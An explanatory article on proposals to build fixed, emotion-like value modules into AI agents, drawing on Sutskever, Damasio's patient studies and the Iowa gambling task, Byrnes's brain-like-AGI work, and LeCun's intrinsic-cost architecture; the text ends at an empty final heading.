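# Emotion-like value signals for AI: could human-like values be built in as a module?

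## What is being proposed, and the terms it needs

An emotion-like signal is an internal state of an AI agent that marks situations as good or bad and changes what the agent does next. Some researchers propose giving agents a separate component that produces such signals, with its basic values fixed in advance, modelled on what hunger, fear or affection seem to do in people. The component would score both the agent's present situation and the situations the agent imagines while planning. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has published a design along these lines, and Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has a version centred on social feelings. One motive is competence, since people seem to make bad decisions without emotions. The other is safety, since an agent with roughly human likes and dislikes might end up wanting roughly what people want.

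The term "emotion-like" does not imply that the agent feels anything. Neuroscientists sometimes define emotion by its function. CompCogNeuro's *Emotion*, for example, defines it as the activity of evolved midbrain and brainstem systems that steer an organism towards meeting its needs. AI researchers can use that definition without taking a position on consciousness. Anthropic's researchers took a similar approach when they reported "functional emotions" in one of the company's language models. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) examines that claim and only partly accepts it.

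### Sutskever's suggestion

Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) is a good informal introduction to the idea. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before he started the company Safe Superintelligence. Patel, a podcaster, asked him what in a human life corresponds to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. Sutskever thought nothing really does, and brought up a medical case he remembered reading about. A man had lost his emotions after a stroke or an accident. He remained articulate, could solve little puzzles and did fine on tests, but he needed hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions.

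Sutskever told the story from memory and named no patient, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence. He conjectured from it that the human value function, a person's running sense of how well things are going, is "modulated by emotions in some important way that's hardcoded by evolution". Patel wondered whether a language model might learn the same thing implicitly from its training text. Sutskever thought it might, but did not find it obvious. The question matters because a model that has already learned human valuations from human writing has less need of a separate component to supply them.

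Patel also remarked on how useful emotions are for something so easy to understand. Sutskever agreed that they are simple compared with most of what people learn, perhaps simple enough for someone to map them out in a form humans can understand. He suspected that this simplicity makes them robust. Complex mechanisms can be very useful, but simple ones stay useful across a wide range of circumstances. Emotions that evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors still serve people in a very different world. They can also guide people poorly, as hunger does where food is abundant, though Sutskever was unsure whether hunger counts as an emotion. Later in the interview he called the human value function extremely robust, with a few exceptions around addiction.

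None of this is a plan to build anything. Sutskever was describing people, and he said it would be "cool" to map the emotions out. What his company was making was still a mystery in late August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), although one of its investors expected a first model within days.

### Reward, value and planning in a game of chess

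Sutskever explained value functions with a lost chess piece, and the same game can carry most of the vocabulary.

Reward is a number that indicates to a learning agent how good or bad the latest outcome is. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The reward defines the task, because the program's success in training is measured only by the total reward it collects over the long run. The program can receive the 1 only at the end of the game, so the reward is a poor guide to what to play on move 15.

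A value function, also called a critic, fills the gap. It is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. A player who blunders away a queen on move 15 knows at once that something has gone wrong, and does not have to wait for the checkmate on move 40 to find out. Formally, the quantity to estimate is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A standard way to learn the estimate V is to correct it after every step:

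V(old position) ← V(old position) + α [ r + γ V(new position) − V(old position) ]

Suppose the program rated the position before the blunder at 0.6 and rates the position after it at 0.1. No reward has arrived, so r is 0. With γ at 1, the bracket comes to −0.5. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.6 to 0.55. The program has learned from the blunder 25 moves before the game ends.

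Sutskever complained that common methods for training reasoning models make little use of value functions. The model takes thousands of steps, a grader scores the finished answer, and that one score becomes the training signal for every step. With a good value function, a model that gives up on a line of proof after a thousand steps could learn immediately that it should not have started it. Patel, recalling the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, raised the difficulty that a problem has so many possible paths that it may be hard to learn what a half-finished one is worth, and that a programmer who has a wrong idea often backs out of it. Sutskever expected deep learning to cope. But he also held that a value function only makes learning faster, and that anything done with one can be done without it, more slowly. If he is right, the argument from competence is weaker than the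 story of the socks suggests, at least for an agent with computing time to spare.

Good players also look ahead. Before moving the queen, a player pictures the opponent's reply and the answer to it, then judges the position each line leads to. An agent's world model predicts the results of an action. Its planner searches possible actions for those whose predicted results score best. Neither contains any preferences, so a planner with a perfect world model could search just as efficiently for the quickest way to lose if losing scored highest.

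The proposed module includes a fixed evaluator, which scores situations and which the agent's own learning cannot change. LeCun calls it the intrinsic cost. The chess program has so far lacked one, but a programmer could add it by building in the table that beginners learn, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and keeping learning from changing it. The table is crude, and it is wrong in a position where giving up the queen forces mate, but it helps in nearly every game, including games unlike any the programmer has seen. A drive is one built-in term of the evaluator, such as avoiding damage or seeking company, much as the queen's value is one line of the table.

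Calling it a module means that it is separate from the rest of the agent, which passes it descriptions of real or imagined situations and gets scores back. An engineer could in principle inspect or replace it without rebuilding everything else.

Sutskever's phrase about a hard-coded value function conflates two of these parts. A value function is learned, so evolution cannot have fixed it in full, but evolution could fix the source of the reward that the value function learns to predict. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, call rewards primary and values secondary, because without rewards there would be nothing for values to estimate. Later in the interview, Patel was also unsure whether to call it a value function or a reward function. The proposal needs both a fixed evaluator that supplies the basic rewards and a learned critic that works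 out which situations lead to them.

Animals show why the basic verdicts should come early and often. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead produced what Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a scaffold of intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding. Similarly, a chess program that would otherwise learn only from checkmate can learn earlier from a penalty for losing its queen.

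### What "hard-coded" can mean

Throughout the debate, something is "hard-coded" if the agent's own learning does not change it. People achieve this in different ways, and much confusion comes from treating those ways as the same.

A programmer can write the rule by hand, as with the chess table or a line of code that returns −10 whenever a robot's bumper registers a collision. Anyone can then read the rule and dispute it. But few things people care about can be detected as simply as a collision.

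Engineers can also train an evaluator and then freeze it. For example, they might train a neural network to predict people's reactions to many situations, then make no further changes to it. The frozen evaluator is as fixed as a handwritten rule but much harder to interpret, because its values are stored in millions of numerical settings that nobody chose individually. Its behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how well it generalises from its training examples.

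In an animal, "hard-coded" means innate. Byrnes, in *Social drives 1*, reserves the term "innate drive" for circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures deep in the brain. He warns that their triggers are often hard to describe and need not match any familiar word such as "envy" or "pride". He also uses "reward" for a signal inside the brain, not for an object such as cheese. Eating cheese causes reward signals in a mouse, provided that the mouse is hungry. This condition matters for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because it shows that an innate circuit with fixed wiring can still respond differently to the same food depending on the state of the body.

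Sutskever used "hardcoded by evolution" to mean innate, but an engineer is likely to take it to mean a handwritten rule. Evidence that a drive is innate in people is therefore not evidence that a programmer could write it down. With current AI methods, the most plausible version to build is a module that is trained and then frozen.

### Emotion inside the decision loop

Most software called "emotional AI" differs from what is proposed here. One branch of the field detects human emotion from faces, voices or text. Another makes robots and animated characters display emotion, so that people find them easier to read or like. A program can do both without any internal state that affects its own choices, so a robot's smile need not reflect any goal the robot is pursuing.

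Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, surveyed 52 papers on learning agents with emotions of their own. They examined how an emotion arises within the agent and how it then influences what the agent learns and does. They excluded the use of human emotion as a teaching signal, such as a person's frown or smile, as a related but distinct topic. The agent does not have to learn its emotions. In the models they reviewed, designers usually tie an emotion to quantities already in the learning process, such as reward or value. One theory behind this work is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's, which holds that bodily feelings act as feedback about how desirable current and imagined situations are. The proposed module is meant to provide the same feedback, and its evaluation of imagined situations connects it to planning.

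### Early versions, and the trouble with social values

The idea that feelings are the human reward function appeared in rough form on internet forums before the more detailed designs. One post, *Emotions = Reward Functions*, starts from the premise that affects, the preprogrammed responses underlying emotion, do for people what a handcrafted reward function does for a learning agent. If so, one could write out all the human affects as reward functions, install different combinations in artificial agents, and see which combinations produce human-like behaviour. The post sketches a few of these functions. For example, surprise could be proportional to the error in the agent's prediction of what it will perceive next.

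The same post raises a problem that the idea still faces. Many affects are about other people, but a newborn agent has no concept of a person. An instruction not to kill humans is useless to a system that hasn't yet learned what "human", "kill" or even "not" means. By the time the system has learned these concepts, according to the post, it is probably too late to start shaping its values. The post proposes imitating infancy by giving the agent a developmental window in which it reliably forms the concept of another agent. The preprogrammed affect would then point to that concept once it exists. The post describes its own pseudocode for this step as a mess.

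Sutskever ran into the same problem. He told Patel that it is easy to see how a genome could make an animal want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the genome can specify a connection from the smell sensor to the neurons that release dopamine. People have no such sensor for being in good standing with others. The brain has to infer this from many pieces of information, yet people care about it very reliably, even people with serious mental and emotional conditions. He considered whether evolution fixed on a physical location in the brain and made whatever fires there matter. But some children have half of their brain surgically removed, and their brain regions all end up in the remaining hemisphere, so he argued that location cannot be the answer and said he knew of no good hypothesis.

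This is a serious gap because the proposal is appealing largely for the social emotions. Hunger and pain are easier to copy, but they would not make an AI considerate.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about the proposal tend to slide between three questions, and a good answer to one of them settles little about the others.

- Can anyone build such a component? For a collision penalty, obviously yes. For something like compassion, the evaluator would have to recognise suffering in whatever form the agent's world model represents it.
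- Would its values be human-like, and would they stay so? A fixed evaluator can remain unchanged while its effects change around it, as hunger did when food became plentiful. There is also the matter of how human anyone wants it to be. Byrnes's catalogue of human social drives includes a "Provocation Reward", which makes people want to pick fights with their enemies, and a faithful copy would bring it along.
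- Whose values would they be? Evolution had no committee, but a module would have authors, and somebody would decide how much weight loyalty gets against fairness.

Byrnes divides the problem somewhat differently in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He works forward from human social instincts, then backward from the motivations we would want an AI to have, and sorts the requirements into technical, strategic, and ethical or societal ones. The technical requirement is that people must be able to write the code. The strategic requirement, which the three questions above leave out, is that the world must become able to withstand a hostile superintelligence built by someone else. A kind-hearted AI could fail to bring this about even if it met every other requirement.

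## What emotions do in human decisions, and how much of it is innate

Sutskever's story of the man and his socks closely resembles the case of a patient whom Antonio Damasio called Elliot. Elliot was in his thirties, a husband and father with a good job at a business firm, when doctors found a tumour the size of a small orange pressing on his frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Elliot recovered physically, but he needed prompting to get ready for work. At the office he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort a client's papers by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and several others, put all his savings into a venture with a disreputable partner, went bankrupt and divorced twice.

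### What Elliot lost and what he kept

In a 1985 medical journal article, Eslinger and Damásio described a patient who was almost certainly the same man. Scans showed damage to the underside of his frontal lobes and the lower part of their inner surfaces, a region now usually called the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The rest of his brain looked normal. His behaviour had been different for eight years, but his measured intelligence was superior, so people thought he was faking illness. Patients with damage higher up or further out in the frontal lobes did not have the same problems.

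Damasio expected Elliot to fail at least the tests that detect frontal damage, but Elliot passed those too. He also knew how people ought to behave. When asked how someone might placate a spouse after breaking a flower pot, he came up with as many sensible ideas as anyone else, and he scored very well on a test of moral reasoning. Yet after one session he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Most of these tests required him only to think up options, without choosing one.

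Sutskever is therefore right about the intelligence and the bad investments, but the cause was a tumour and its removal, not a stroke or an accident as he remembered. He is also right about the indecision. Another of Damasio's patients with similar damage spent most of half an hour weighing two possible dates for his next appointment. When the researchers told him to take the second, he said that was fine and put his diary away.

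Elliot still had some emotions, so Sutskever was wrong to say that he had lost them altogether. He had a quiet sense of humour and occasionally a flash of anger that passed quickly. But he wasn't distressed by his own ruin, which he described with detachment, and he told Damasio that subjects which had once moved him strongly no longer did.

Damasio's group measured the loss in similar patients by recording skin conductance, which rises slightly when an emotion activates the sweat glands. The patients responded normally to a handclap or a flash of light. The researchers then showed them hundreds of slides, mostly bland, with an occasional disturbing picture. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere in the brain responded strongly to the disturbing pictures. The patients with frontal damage showed no such response, although they could describe exactly what was horrible about each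 picture.

One injury can damage two abilities at once, so none of this proves that the missing feeling caused the bad decisions. Elliot had also lost white matter deep in the right frontal lobe, which disabled much of the cortex there, and Damasio considered whether a subtle fault in working memory contributed to the problem. All twelve patients of this type whom Damasio had studied by then had both flat emotion and poor decision-making. That makes a connection likely but doesn't show which one causes the other.

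### From an imagined outcome to a gut feeling

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("soma" is Greek for "body"). His example is a business owner who could win a valuable client, but the client is the sworn enemy of the owner's best friend.

1. The owner imagines an outcome, such as the friend seeing the two of them together.
2. Networks in the prefrontal cortex react to this image automatically. They store associations, built up over a lifetime, between kinds of situation and the emotions that came with them. They send signals to the amygdala and other structures, which change the heartbeat, the gut, the muscles and the hormones.
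3. The brain registers the bodily change, and the owner has an unpleasant gut feeling alongside the image. Sometimes the brain skips the body and directly produces the activity that the bodily change would have caused. Damasio calls this an "as if" mechanism.
4. The feeling biases the choice. The owner drops the option at once, or examines it more carefully, and then reasons about whatever is left.

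Markers can also be positive, as when the thought of a future career makes medical school bearable. Damasio holds that they can work consciously or outside awareness. They aid reasoning rather than replace it, by shortening the list of options a person has to reason through, much as a good chess player never seriously considers most legal moves.

The "as if" mechanism is the part of Damasio's account most relevant to designing artificial agents. If a simulated bodily response can bias a choice, an agent without a body may need only an internal signal that has the same effect. But Damasio thought that people develop this mechanism after years of experience with actual bodily responses.

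His argument that people need markers rests on the limits of human attention and working memory. Someone who decided everything by cost-benefit analysis would have to hold dozens of gains and losses in mind, far more than a person can. A computer can store the whole list, but possible futures multiply too fast for any computer to examine them all, so a planner needs a way to discard most of them early. That is a good reason to give an agent a learned critic, but a weaker reason to make the critic resemble human emotion.

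Markers can also do harm. The patient who dithered over his appointment had driven to the laboratory the day before on icy roads. He saw the woman ahead of him skid, brake in panic and slide into a ditch, then drove calmly across the same patch of ice. Damasio thought the lack of a normal marker had helped him. He made a similar point about airline pilots, who must not let feelings interfere with the details of a difficult landing but still need them to stay mindful of their larger responsibility for the passengers. An engineer copying the mechanism would have to decide where in the agent's planning it should be strong and where weak.

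### The Iowa gambling task

Since Elliot passed nearly every laboratory test, Damasio's group needed one that he would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. The player borrows $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. Nobody tells the player which decks are worse, or that the game will end after 100 cards.

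| Decks | Payment per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B look attractive because they pay twice as much as C and D, but a single penalty can be as large as $1,250. Healthy players try all four decks, often lean towards A and B at first, and switch to C and D within about thirty cards. The patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing A and B, and halfway through they were bankrupt and had to borrow more. Elliot considered himself cautious and knew by the end of the game which decks were bad, yet he made the same mistakes when he played again some months later with new cards and labels. Losing did affect the patients. After a penalty they avoided the deck it had come from, as healthy players did, but then they returned to it.

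Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, recorded skin conductance in seven patients and twelve healthy people during the game. Both groups responded after winning or losing money. After a number of cards, the healthy players began to respond while considering which deck to choose as well. The patients never developed this anticipatory response, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

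In 1997 Bechara's group went further and reported that healthy players begin to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before choosing from them, while still unable to say which decks are bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 and questioned the players in more detail. People who were choosing well could usually explain why, and players reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. If so, good play does not require a bodily signal that comes before knowledge.

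Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They added that the hypothesis concerns what happens between knowing and acting, whether or not the process is conscious. That point is fair for Elliot, who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway, but it does less to support the 1997 claim. Later skin conductance recordings also counted against that claim. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards, and before that their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks.

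Another problem, which Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence observed in a critical review, is that the evidence for the hypothesis comes largely from this one game, and patients could do badly at it for other reasons. They may like risk more than other people do. The bad decks also begin with a run of wins, and patients may find it hard to abandon a choice that paid off at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards to remove that early run, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. Even healthy players often judge a deck by how rarely it produces a loss, so a deck that loses money overall can look good if its penalties are large but rare.

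The experiments give good evidence that something in the ventromedial cortex helps people act on what they know about the future, but much weaker evidence that it works through feedback from the body. An AI designer doesn't need the second claim. The first is enough to suggest that a system can do very well on tests and still be bad at using what it knows to make choices.

### Learned values on an innate base

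Elliot's case is mostly evidence about learning, although Sutskever took it as a hint that evolution hard-codes something important into human valuation. Damasio distinguishes primary emotions, such as alarm at a sudden scream, from secondary emotions, which people learn to associate with particular kinds of situation. Damage like Elliot's impairs the secondary emotions and largely spares the primary ones. The secondary emotions correspond roughly to the critic in the proposed module, and the primary ones to its fixed evaluator.

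Damasio thinks the learned part needs an innate base. He describes an internal preference system that avoids pain and seeks pleasure from the start, and is probably tuned in advance to social situations. But he attributes most of the markers that adults use to upbringing and education, and he feared that a sick culture could give a healthy brain bad markers. If he is right, an agent with an exact copy of the innate base would still need something like a decent upbringing to develop human values.

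Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, examined two adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities, but their social behaviour was severely impaired and they were largely insensitive to future consequences. Unlike Elliot, they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. One explanation is that Elliot had learned the rules before his tumour and retained them as factual knowledge, while these two had lacked the emotional signals that would have helped them learn the rules. Two patients are too few to establish this, but if it is right, an emotion-like signal has some of its most important effects during training, and adding one to an already trained AI system might be too late.

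### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes gives a more explicit account of what is innate. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its early outputs are random and become useful only through experience. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It runs innate reactions and sends the learning subsystem its rewards and other training signals. Squirrels and people may have broadly similar learning machinery, but the steering subsystem rewards burying nuts in squirrels and social standing in people.

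Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to what programmers call business logic, the specific rules a program applies to specific cases, such as which form a company must attach to its tax return in Texas. A mouse, for example, runs when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, because the blob is often a bird. The genome cannot connect this reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and no one can say in advance which neurons will represent expanding blobs, or whether any will. The mouse therefore has a second, innate visual system in the brainstem with a crude blob detector. Byrnes would put two sensory systems into an artificial agent for the same reason.

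Sutskever's puzzle is how innate circuits can respond to learned concepts such as social standing. Byrnes proposes that parts of the learning subsystem learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, which connects innate reactions to new ideas. Asterisk illustrates this with laughter. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus set off laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. Over the years a person learns to recognise more abstract mixtures of threat and safety and ends up laughing at jokes, so almost everything an adult finds funny is learned, even though the trigger is innate.

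Whether cheese rewards a mouse depends on how hungry the mouse is, and an experiment with salt suggests that such a change need not be learned. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes rats that normally dislike an intensely salty taste but start to want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. A critic that had only averaged the rats' past experience of salt would still have rated it as bad. A machine that copied this arrangement would need to represent its own needs and use them to adjust its scores, as well as storing a list of good and bad things.

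### Evidence from cell types and stimulated brains

The newest evidence for Byrnes's division comes from atlases that sort the neurons of the mouse brain by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions contain the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe the pattern as a pair of power laws, in which the number of cell types grows roughly as

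cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

with k below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. On their account, evolution enlarges the first by repeating the same few units, much as engineers add parameters to a neural network. It enlarges the second by adding new kinds of cell for new jobs.

Chen and Macosko's interpretation of the cell counts depends on Byrnes's theory, though the counts themselves do not. They thank him for inspiring the interpretation, so their agreement with him is not independent support. Variety alone is also weak evidence of what the cells do. Swallowing requires an innate circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, and hundreds of similar routines could account for much of the variety without any circuit for kindness.

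Chen and Macosko count compassion and social bonding among the innate drives. They point to patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases show that deep structures can set off complex feelings in adults, but adults have already learned what shame is, so the cases do not show that the feeling existed before the learning. There is stronger evidence that a simpler drive, the wish for company, is innate. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help to make isolation unpleasant and increase socialising afterwards.

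The boundary between the two subsystems is also disputed. Byrnes puts the amygdala among the parts that learn from scratch, whereas Damasio treats it as central to the innate machinery of primary emotion. An engineer who wanted to copy only the innate part would need to know which of them is right.

If Byrnes is broadly right, copying human emotion is possible in principle but harder than Sutskever hoped when he guessed that emotions might be simple enough to map. Asterisk estimates that perhaps hundreds to thousands of steering signals have their own learned predictors. An AI doesn't need the signals for vomiting or goosebumps, but nobody has worked out which of the others compassion depends on.

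Byrnes also does not expect these drives to appear by default. He thinks a brain-like AI will need some innate curiosity early in training, or it will never learn much. He does not think it will need social instincts, and he cites high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual ones and still understand the world well. Damasio used sociopaths to argue nearly the opposite, because they often repeat crimes that ruin their own lives. Both descriptions may fit some people. Byrnes's is more worrying for AI safety, since it means developers could build a highly competent agent without having to make it care about anyone.

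### A short list, or hardly any list

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed a much shorter list of seven emotional systems that mammals share, based largely on electrical stimulation of deep brain regions in animals. He capitalized their names to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (the distress of separation, which he later also called GRIEF) and PLAY. Young rats still played after his group removed their cortex soon after birth, which is hard to explain if play depends on concepts that the cortex learns.

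Panksepp's list is the most convenient for an engineer, who could start with seven drives and study how they interact. But CARE is mainly the nurturing of offspring, and a designer would have to extend it a long way to get concern for strangers. Few designers would want to copy RAGE, or the similar Provocation Reward that Byrnes describes.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that people construct emotions rather than being born with a fixed set of them. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts and regulates the body's needs, which produces a general feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated. People turn that feeling into anger or fear by interpreting it with concepts they have learned from their culture. For example, they might interpret a racing heart as dread before an exam but as excitement before a date. Barrett cites reviews of many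 experiments, which found no pattern of bodily changes that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. She accepts that animals have innate circuits for freezing or fleeing, but denies that these circuits are the same thing as the emotion of fear.

Part of this dispute is about what the word "emotion" should cover. Neither Byrnes nor Barrett expects innate circuits to match English words neatly, so both would tell a programmer not to look for the brain's guilt function. They disagree about how much specific guidance is innate. On Barrett's view, a designer could copy only a coarse signal tied to the needs of a body or a substitute for one. Guilt and compassion would have to come from concepts the agent learned, so the people who chose its training would have far more influence over its values than whoever wrote the evaluator.

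Cecilia Heyes, also a psychologist, makes a narrower argument that bears directly on the safety case. She distinguishes automatically catching another person's feelings from more deliberately understanding what that person is going through, and she argues that even the automatic part is largely learned. A crying baby hears its own cries and comes to associate the sound with its distress. Adults strengthen such links when they mirror a child's expressions or share its excitement. Later, another person's crying or frown can set off the matching feeling. Newborns sometimes cry when they hear other babies cry, but Heyes does not consider this good evidence of inborn empathy, partly because the noise may just be unpleasant.

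Her account still requires innate distress and an innate ability to form associations. These would be much easier to build than a compassion circuit. But an agent that had its own distress signal and trained alone would never connect that signal with anyone else's suffering. Its developers would have to give it a kind of childhood, in which people's expressions regularly coincided with the agent's own states. They would also have to protect the learned associations, because later experience can weaken them, and a fixed evaluator containing only the distress signal would not preserve them.

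## How a fixed evaluator and a learned predictor would score possible futures

Whichever account of human emotion is right, an engineer who wants to copy emotion has to decide where the fixed part goes, what input it gets and how its scores affect behaviour. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper by LeCun (2022), gives the most explicit answer. LeCun says that almost all of its ideas are older and that his proposal is a way to combine them. He wants built-in objectives to drive the agent, rather than hard-wired programs or external rewards.

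### The parts and the planning loop

LeCun's agent has a world model and a perception module, which estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. He calls the planner the "actor". A short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a "configurator" adjusts the other parts to suit the task. The scores come from the cost module, which contains the fixed evaluator (the intrinsic cost) and the critic.

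The cost module produces a single number that represents the agent's level of "discomfort". High numbers are bad, so a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. When the agent has time to think, it plans as follows:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s₀.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T.
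4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until it settles on a cheap plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, then looks at the world again and starts over.

The cost of a plan is therefore a sum over predicted states:

cost of plan = C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

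IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate (LeCun also calls the critic the "trainable cost"). The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

For a robot, LeCun suggests drives that would penalise overloaded joints, extreme heat and a low battery, and others that would reward standing up, exploring and having an observable effect on the world. He also suggests social drives that would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. In 2025 he singled out empathy and submission to humans. His 2022 paper doesn't explain how to compute the social drives, and Byrnes has argued that the design leaves its alignment problem unsolved.

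In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward comes from the environment, and the agent can discover it only by acting. LeCun puts the evaluator inside the agent, so the agent can apply it to futures that never happen. He also makes every module differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost. It can then adjust the whole plan to lower that cost without acting in the real world. This works well for continuous choices, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For a discrete choice, such as turning left or right at a fork, the actor might have to search through the options instead.

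### Two ways to play with a child

A robot that plays with a small child could have an intrinsic cost with two drives, both adapted from LeCun's list. The child's pain raises the cost, and the child's joy lowers it.

cost = w × pain seen − joy seen

The robot is comparing two games. In plan A, it swings the child around by the arms, fast and roughly, and the world model predicts a total of 0.9 joy and 0.4 pain. In plan B, it swings the child slowly and gently, and the model predicts a total of 0.5 joy and no pain.

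| Weight on pain | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 2 | 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 | −0.5 | B |
| w = 1 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | −0.5 | tie |
| w = 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 | −0.5 | A |

The robot with w = 0.5 has the same drives as the robot with w = 2 and recognises pain just as well, but it plays roughly. Knowing an agent's drives is therefore not enough to predict how it will treat people. The accuracy of the world model matters as much as the weight. If the world model predicted only 0.2 pain for plan A, the two plans would tie at w = 2 instead, and the previously gentle robot would have no preference between the two games.

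LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could otherwise collapse or drift in a bad direction. But his design is less fixed than it first appears, because he lets the configurator set the weights u₁ to uₖ so that the agent can concentrate on different things at different times. In the playground, a configurator that lowered w from 2 to 0.5 would make a gentle robot rough without changing either drive.

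LeCun would keep the adjustment of the intrinsic cost simple, because complex adjustments could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. Some adjustment is useful, since a robot with a full battery has no reason to look for a socket. But LeCun expects the configurator, which he calls the most mysterious part of the design, to learn, so the weights it controls would not be hard-coded. An engineer might let it vary the weight on battery charge but freeze the weights on anything that concerns people.

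### What the critic adds

Running the world model takes a lot of computation, so the agent can simulate only a limited time ahead. The critic estimates the discomfort that would come after that.

Suppose the joy and pain in the playground arrive over three moments. Plan A brings joy of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and pain of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 as the child's arms begin to hurt. Plan B brings joy of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With w = 2, the costs are:

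| | First moment | Second moment | Third moment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Plan B | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

A robot that simulates only the first two moments compares −0.4 with −0.3 and chooses the rough game, even though its drives and weights are the ones that should make it gentle. A critic that has learned what usually follows rough play would add 0.3 to plan A and −0.2 to plan B, which restores the correct choice. (The example adds the critic's estimate only after the last simulated moment. LeCun's formula adds it at every moment, which could count the same later pain more than once unless the critic's own weights compensated.)

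The critic learns from the agent's memory. The intrinsic cost stores records there, each with a time, a state and the cost of that state. In training, the critic retrieves an old state together with the cost that the agent recorded some time δ later, and adjusts itself to shrink the squared error

( IC(state at time τ + δ) − TC(state at time τ) )²

If the critic predicted 0 when the child was laughing and the recorded cost a moment later was 0.3, the squared error is 0.09, and training raises the critic's prediction for similar states. This simplest version predicts discomfort at a single later moment. LeCun mentions richer versions that predict a discounted sum of future costs, as the value function in the chess example does.

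The stored states can be imagined as well as perceived, so the agent could learn to avoid a fire without ever having been near one. But if the world model is mistaken, the critic would be trained on its errors too.

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the brain structures behind immediate feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger. He suggests that fear and elation belong to the critic because they come from anticipating an outcome, though he also includes "instinctive fears" among the fixed drives. He concludes that agents of this kind will "inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". Much as in Damasio's account, the learned part depends on experience, so a designer can decide in advance what hurts the robot but not everything it will come to fear. A robot that trained only with people who hid their pain would have little chance to learn to anticipate hurting anyone.

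Planning is also slow, and LeCun's agent can plan for only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. The agent therefore turns repeated plans into habits. A separate network learns to imitate the planned actions, then acts directly on what the agent perceives. The cost module still records how habitual actions turn out but plays no part in choosing them. If engineers found their robot too rough and raised w from 0.5 to 2, its planned behaviour would improve at once, but its habits would keep the old weighting until it retrained them.

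### Where the programme stands in 2026

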